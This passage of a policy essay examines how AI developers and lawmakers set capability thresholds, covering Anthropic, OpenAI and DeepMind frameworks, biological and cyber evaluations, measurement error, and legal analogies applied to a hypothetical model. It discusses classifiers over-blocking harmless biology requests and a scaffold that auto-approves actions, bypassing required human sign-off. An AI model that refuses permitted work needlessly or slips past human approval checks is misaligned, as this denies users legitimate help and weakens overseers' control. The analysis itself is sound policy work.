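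The July version excludes a case in which AI tools keep progress steady while other sources of progress run out. Progress might then be twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is just below the limit of 2, and whether the company has crossed it is still disputed.

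OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework reduced four levels to two, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High abilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical abilities as those that could open unprecedented ones. The revision also moved persuasion, previously its own category, to other policies.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost or resources needed for a major attack. The September version refers instead to severe additional harm, which is closer to what people worry about but harder to measure. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for some hazards and combined its sections on AI research and misaligned AI. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier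 Risk, calls the update an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

The first well-known decision under these policies came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy then required it to show that a new model was far enough from each threshold. The model's *System card*, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, describes tests that included virology problems, questioning by experts, and attempts to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

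In one trial, people without specialist training had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in an article reproduced by Longterm Wiki that someone might try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

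Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not concluded that the model had crossed it, but the safeguards applied unless the model was shown to be safe.

### The biological judgements of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having reached CB-1, and the difficult question was whether they had reached CB-2. On 26 May it changed the definition of CB-2, calling the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

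Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. In their system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That comes close to the old definition, though that definition also concerned new weapons of catastrophic power. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a model that helps an expert team without replacing its experts is now classified differently.

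Anthropic based its September decision on Claude Opus 5.5 partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had judged "with some uncertainty" to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models differed only modestly across the biological tests. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to replace rare experts. Anthropic therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

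Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which participants worked on two research problems with the model's help. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare-earth elements. The evidence pointed both ways:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
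- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 and 14 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report from this or earlier exercises had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

The participants also had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may have understated what the model could do with better software. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the verdict. He also doubted that this method would predict a sudden advance.

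Comparing each model with the previous one carries another risk, familiar from the sorites paradox. If each model is only modestly better than the last, the company could reasonably judge every step too small to matter and still end up past CB-2. Comparing each model with a fixed standard would avoid this, if the company had set the standard beforehand.

Anthropic also changed how it handled doubt in 2026. When it was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it acted as if the model had. For the CB-2 threshold, it gave its best judgement and reported its doubt. The change made less practical difference than it might seem to, because Anthropic gave Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 expanded biological safeguards, which resemble its planned response to CB-2. A company can act cautiously without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, but outsiders may then find it harder to tell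 which promises apply.

### OpenAI's decision about Astra

OpenAI made a decision more like the one in May 2025 while it was still developing GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, reports that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. Based on these tests and experts' assessments, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

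This conclusion was more serious than Anthropic's about Opus 4 because it concerned Critical, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development. Waiting until the September release could have left the model inadequately protected inside OpenAI for weeks.

A cyber test can be fairly realistic because the attacker and the target are both software. Testers can set up a copy of a company's network and see whether the model breaks in. Biology is harder to test, since nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a biological weapon.

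### From written answers to laboratory work

Most biological tests measure what people or models can write. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether help from AI carries over to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

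AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of 76 without it (6.6%). In another study that same year, Opus 4 had raised scores on written plans about 2.5-fold. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a good written plan is weak evidence that someone will succeed in the lab. A novice also has to keep cells alive, handle tiny volumes of liquid accurately and notice when a sample looks wrong.

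The trial is not strong evidence that AI gives novices no help, because with so few successes even a large effect could have gone undetected. If ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as without it, the difference still would not have been statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

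The models also date from mid-2025, well before Mythos 5.2. Because the participants were novices, the result applies mainly to CB-1, while CB-2 concerns well-funded teams whose members already have laboratory skills. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists from using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't establish that the scientists intended to make a weapon, but it suggests that a trial of novices leaves out some of the people who matter most.

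### Allowing for measurement error

Even a test of exactly the right ability would give slightly different scores on different days. Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score is at least 50, and the test's errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard error of 5, so about two-thirds of measured scores fall within 5 points of the true one. A model whose true score is 53 will then score below 50 about 27% of the time, and a company that acts only on measured scores of 50 or more would miss it in those cases.

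The company could act at a lower score instead, such as 42:

| True score | Chance of action if the company acts at 50 | Chance of action if the company acts at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (safe) | 2% | 34% |
| 47 (safe) | 27% | 84% |
| 53 (dangerous) | 73% | 99% |
| 60 (dangerous) | 98% | almost 100% |

Acting at 42 reduces the chance of missing the model at 53 from 27% to about 1%, but a harmless model at 47 then triggers the safeguards 84% of the time.

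A more precise test improves both figures. With four times as many independent questions, the standard error falls to 2.5. The company could then act at 47.5, still miss the model at 53 only about 1% of the time, and flag the model at 47 about 42% of the time. But more questions won't correct a test that measures the wrong thing, such as written plans if they are a poor guide to laboratory success.

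### Caution and judgement

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that missing a danger could do far more harm than raising a false alarm. The same argument supports adopting safeguards early, and on weaker evidence than a ban would need, because safeguards are much milder and a company can relax them later.

Unnecessary safeguards still do harm, largely to people doing legitimate work. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious request it received. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted to reduce false alarms, and it kept the restrictions on work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.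 The change shows that a company can reverse excessive caution, though researchers had already spent about two months with the stricter version.

The main objection is that "we cannot rule it out" makes the threshold a matter of judgement. Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so the company has to decide how much doubt is too much, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Careless testing adds to the difficulty, because a company that has run few tests has less evidence of danger but is also less able to rule it out.

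In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an AI research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz more bluntly describes such decisions as "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually turn out well.

Even if a company acted only on clear proof, someone would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" helping a novice and which score represents that much help. A more cautious rule can be just as definite. For example, a company could announce before testing that it will act at a score of 42 rather than 50.

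Anthropic's first policy set a fixed safety margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that number with a general requirement to estimate how further training and research would affect a model's abilities, because it said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

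## How can rules work when the categories are blurred?

Anthropic replaced a rule with a standard when it gave up its fixed safety margin. A rule, such as a 70 mph speed limit, sets out in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves someone to judge afterwards whether a person complied. Lawmakers have long had to choose between the two for things that come in degrees, and some of what they learned applies to AI.

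### Rules and standards

In December 1995, Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit for cars with a requirement to drive at a speed that was reasonable under the conditions. A police officer then stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour, which the officer considered unreasonable, but the officer gave no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. The state's supreme court struck down the law in 1998 because it was too vague, and legislators brought back numerical limits the following year.

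The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in 1992. A rule takes more work to write, because legislators have to decide the right answer for many situations in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess what it requires and courts have to settle each dispute. Rules therefore make more sense when the same situation comes up very often, as it does on a road. Companies release leading AI models much less often, and each model differs from the last, which favours standards.

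An exact rule can also be wrong. In 1927 the US Supreme Court said that a driver who could not tell whether a train was coming should stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later it abandoned this rule, because at some crossings what a driver saw from the tracks would be out of date by the time he had walked back to his car and driven across. The judges had fixed the details before they knew enough about crossings, and people who write exact rules for future AI systems risk doing the same.

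In the United States, the void-for-vagueness doctrine limits the use of standards in criminal law. A court can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people would have to guess what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors enforce it as they please. A court struck down a Montana law on this basis, and could do the same to a bill that imprisons people over a loosely defined superintelligence.

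The vagueness doctrine allows some imprecise wording. Even in *Johnson v. United States*, the Supreme Court accepted that a law may use a standard like "substantial risk" if it is applied to what someone actually did rather than to an imagined typical crime. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is only a fine, when the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, or when a business can ask a regulator in advance. A government could therefore use a vague definition of advanced AI to decide who must file a report, even if the same definition would be too vague to support a prosecution.

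### When an arbitrary line is acceptable

Few people object to an age of majority, even though nobody matures overnight at 18. Age follows maturity fairly closely, anyone can check it, and nobody can change it. Mistakes are also usually small, since a mature 17-year-old has to wait only a few months. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court used 18 as the line even for the death penalty, barring it for crimes committed before that age. The Court acknowledged that some people under 18 are more mature than some adults, but held that a line was necessary.

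Nine years later, in *Hall v. Florida*, the same court rejected a different line. Florida refused to consider further evidence of intellectual disability from death row prisoners whose IQ score was above 70. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71, but because IQ tests have a margin of error, his true score probably lay between 66 and 76. The court held that a prisoner so close to the line must be allowed to present other evidence.

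An IQ score is an estimate, unlike the exact age on a birth certificate, but Florida had treated the score as final. Scores on AI tests are also estimates. They depend on the scaffold too, and a developer can train a model to do better or worse on a particular test. Training compute is more like age, because the developer has a record of it. But age predicts maturity about as well now as it did ten years ago, while the ability that a given amount of compute produces changes every year.

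Countries also set different age limits for different purposes. An American can vote at 18 but cannot buy alcohol until 21, and nobody has to decide at which age adulthood truly begins.

### The levels of driving automation

The closest precedent for a level scheme in law comes from driving. SAE International, an engineering organisation, published its levels of driving automation in 2014 and has revised them several times.

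| Level | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
| 1 | The car controls either steering or speed, and the person does the rest |
| 2 | The car controls both, and the person watches the road |
| 3 | The car drives under certain conditions, and the person takes over when it asks |
| 4 | The car drives under certain conditions and can reach safety without help |
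| 5 | The car drives anywhere a person could |

The levels of driving automation describe how the manufacturer intends the car and the person to divide the work, not how well the car drives. An empty shuttle that drives slowly around one university campus is at level 4, while a car that handles most of a country's roads is at level 2 if someone has to watch it.

The US road safety agency had its own levels of driving automation but adopted SAE's in 2016. California's rules for autonomous vehicles cover levels 3 to 5, and a 2021 federal order sets different crash-reporting requirements for level 2 than for the levels above it.

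These uses gave manufacturers a reason to care about the level number. In 2020 Tesla told California officials that the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package was at level 2, which kept it outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. The claim fit the definitions, because the driver still had to supervise, but a buyer could easily conclude from the product's name that the car needed no supervision. People can also mistake the level numbers for a ranking of quality.

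Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a single boundary, based on who is responsible for the driving, instead of the levels of driving automation. Officials can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the car is driving itself, a company is responsible for how it drives, rather than the person in the driver's seat.

Morris and colleagues hoped that their grid would give AI researchers a common language, as SAE's levels had done for driving. Driving is easier to divide into levels because it is one task, and because traffic law already made a particular person responsible for it. Driving skill comes in degrees, but whether someone must watch the road has a yes-or-no answer. No single duty passes from people to machines when an AI system becomes an AGI. A manufacturer's intentions are also a fairly good guide to what a car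 can do, whereas language models often acquire skills that nobody planned.

### Triggers for specific abilities

A hypothetical model shows how other designs would treat a borderline case. Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Wren:

- Its training took 6 × 10^25 operations.
- It outperforms the median professional at law, programming and mathematics, but it is poor at interpreting images and remembers nothing between sessions.
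- It can work alone on software for about a day.
- It adds little to what a virologist already knows, and it needs people to choose its experiments when it does AI research.
- On a test of hacking ability, where 50 marks the start of serious danger, it scores 48 with a standard error of 5.

If all true scores were equally likely before the test, there is about a one-in-three chance that Wren's true score is 50 or more.

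*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes basing policy on three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It argues that there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, because AI's abilities develop unevenly. Under this proposal, the rules for Wren would depend on whether it has any of the three abilities, not on whether it is an AGI.

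This approach greatly narrows the dispute about Wren. Wren falls short on virology and autonomous research, and its poor image recognition no longer matters. People would still have to argue about its hacking, because "highly sophisticated" is too vague to show whether the line should be at 48 or 50. But they would be arguing about one test, and a better test could help settle the matter.

A list of abilities can also cover too much. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft law from the campaign group ControlAI, defines a cyberattack capability as the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently. The definition sets no minimum difficulty, so it could cover a simple program that tries "password" on a thousand accounts. The bill also lists the ability to independently obtain enough money to acquire things such as infrastructure or services. A trading program that earned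 enough to rent a server might qualify.

The main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* returns to a much vaguer boundary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think powerful states will threaten to sabotage any "destabilizing" AI project, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, to deter one another from using AI to seize control. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. But a government would have to judge whether a rival's training run was an ordinary commercial project or a bid for dominance. No court would review its decision, and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution, and they recommend that states communicate their thresholds clearly and make data centres more transparent to one another.

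### Firm limits on a spectrum

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, also doubts that AI has natural stages but wants firm limits anyway. He argues that there is no single "human level" because people differ greatly and their abilities are only partly correlated. He describes autonomy as a spectrum from passive tools to independent agents. He still names several levels of general-purpose AI because he thinks they mark important changes in its effects on society.

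Aguirre's "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, a far higher standard than most definitions of AGI set. It combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the worst dangers come from this combination, and that a system lacking any one of the three is much easier to control.

To prevent superintelligence, he proposes that governments cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations and the model's running speed at 10^20 operations per second. He concedes that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI, and there he relies more on liability and regulation. Anyone who built or operated a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. If one property was absent or reliably under control, they would normally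 have to pay only if they were at fault.

Someone can consistently believe that abilities form a continuum and support a cap, just as someone can believe that people mature gradually and support an age of majority. Aguirre also sets his exact limits on computation, which can be measured. But his own figures give reasons to doubt that those limits track the danger closely enough. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs about 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to write at human speed, so the speed cap would allow the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 copies writing at that speed. OpenAI's o3 may have needed about 10^20 to solve unfamiliar puzzles at human speed, which would use the whole allowance.

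He also acknowledges that better algorithms could make the total cap obsolete. He would let governments adjust the caps, so the limits would be firm at any given time but could change later.

Wren is far below the cap, but it is debatable whether it has all three properties, particularly because a day of independent work might not count as high autonomy. Its developer could strengthen the case for the milder liability by making Wren ask a person before every important action. Aguirre wants this effect because it rewards companies for building systems that people can control. But a customer might then write a scaffold that approves every request automatically. Under Aguirre's proposal, someone injured by a system with all three properties could recover the entire loss from either the developer or the customer.

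Requiring all three properties (intelligence, autonomy and generality) is a version of the minimum rule, under which the weakest ability determines the result. This can exclude a very dangerous system. An agent that only designed viruses might be highly intelligent and autonomous but not general, so its maker might face only fault-based liability. A rule triggered by expert-level virology skill would cover it.

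Liability is also weak because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Aguirre would therefore let judges halt dangerous work before any harm occurred, and would add personal criminal liability in some cases. In those cases, an American prosecutor would have to show that the terms "high autonomy" and "great generality" gave fair notice of what the law prohibited.

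### Filters, designations and revised lists

A regulator could instead use a measure that is easy to calculate, such as training compute, to choose which models to test. Wren would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations but not California's threshold of 10^26.

The choice of filter can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and a filter selects 200 for testing, including 40 of the dangerous ones. If the test identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the results are:

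| | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then test | 36 | 14 | 16 |
| Test every model | 45 | 5 | 95 |

The filter causes ten of the 14 misses, but testing everything would take five times as many tests and flag almost six times as many harmless models.

A regulator that can designate individual models, as the European Commission can, may catch some that a filter misses. ControlAI proposes a British regulator that could prohibit specific dangerous behaviours even in models below the normal thresholds. Designation also solves much of the fair notice problem, because a company that receives a formal decision about its model no longer has to guess whether the rules apply to it.

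Designation by a regulator can lead to disputes and delay. After the 2008 financial crisis, a US council gained the power to designate companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. It designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, and MetLife sued. In 2016 a judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. An AI developer could bring a similar case, and the model might be two generations old by the time the court ruled.

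A law can also leave the details to a list that officials revise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow bill on frontier AI that delegates technical decisions, such as thresholds and evaluation methods. American health officials already keep a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which they must review at least every two years.

A fixed schedule tells companies when the rules may change and prevents officials from forgetting about them, but two years is a long time in AI. Suppose officials set the danger level for hacking at 50, and new research then showed that models scoring 45 could break into hospitals. Wren would remain outside the category until the next revision unless officials could also make urgent changes. Delegation also moves important choices away from elected legislators, who can limit this by deciding which dangers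 belong on the list and leaving only the measurements to officials.

### Duties that rise in steps

All these designs become more workable if less depends on any one dividing line. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies set a series of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each level with its own safeguards. It is modeled on the categories that American agencies use for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

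Laboratory safety levels are a useful precedent because they depend on the work as well as the microbe. American guidance recommends level 2 precautions for handling ordinary clinical samples that contain HIV, but level 3 for growing the virus in large quantities. A hazard level for AI could likewise depend on whether Wren answers questions in a chat window or runs as ten thousand agents with access to the internet.

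For hacking ability, the duties might begin at these scores:

| Score | Additional duty |
|---|---|
| 40 | Report serious incidents |
| 45 | Pay for an outside test |
| 50 | Check customers' identities |
| 55 | Keep the trained model secret |
| 60 | Isolate the model during development |

At a score of 48, the first two duties would apply to Wren. If its true ability were 53, only the identity checks would be missing. Under a single threshold at 50, no duties would apply. With several thresholds, a developer would also gain less by pushing a model's score just below one of them.

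Steps help less when the decision is all or nothing. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, cannot take them back. Other people can then remove the safeguards or train the model on dangerous material, and nobody can monitor how they use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want thorough testing and independent evaluation before anyone publishes the weights of a model that might have catastrophic abilities. A one-in-three chance that Wren is dangerous might be acceptable if it runs as a service that its developer can switch off, but not if its weights are published.

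### Who pays for a mistake?

Each design spreads the cost of a wrong classification differently:

| Design | If it wrongly covers Wren | If it wrongly leaves Wren out |
|---|---|---|
| Ability triggers | The developer, and security researchers who lose a useful tool | People whose computers Wren helps to attack |
| Several properties, with strict liability | The developer and its customers, through insurance and extra supervision | Injured people, who have to prove that someone was at fault |
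| Filter, then testing | The developer or regulator, whichever pays for the tests | The public, because nobody has to test Wren |
| Designation | The developer, until it wins an appeal | The public, until the regulator notices |
| Scheduled lists | The developer, until the next revision | The public, until the next revision |
| Duties in steps | The developer, usually for one unnecessary duty | The public, usually for one missing safeguard |

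In every row, a false alarm first harms the developer and its customers, while a missed danger mainly harms people who had no say. A company that classifies its own models therefore has a reason to prefer missed dangers to false alarms, unless the law makes it bear the consequences of both.

Contracts can move the cost again. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law leaves powerful developers too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to identify the risks. The committee wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it. If Wren's developer sold it to a small charity, the charity could hardly repeat the hacking test, so the developer would bear most of the responsibility for that danger.

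Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The first is that the country has no definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee says decisions about which risks to accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

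This approach starts from the harm people want to prevent rather than from a stage of AI, so Parliament would not need to settle whether Wren is an AGI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also suggests that several approaches may be needed together, including specific rules for known risks and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The rules would give certainty about dangers people understand, and the duty would cover those nobody had listed.

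British safety regulators already combine rules and standards on a continuous scale. For hazards such as chemical plants, they generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, a company has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If prosecutors charge it with failing to do so, it has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

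Applying the same method to AI would require an estimate of the risk. For a chemical plant, engineers can base that estimate on decades of records of leaking valves and failed pumps. No comparable record exists for Wren, and converting a hacking score of 48 into a yearly chance of death requires assumptions about who will use the model, what they will attack and how well their targets can defend themselves.
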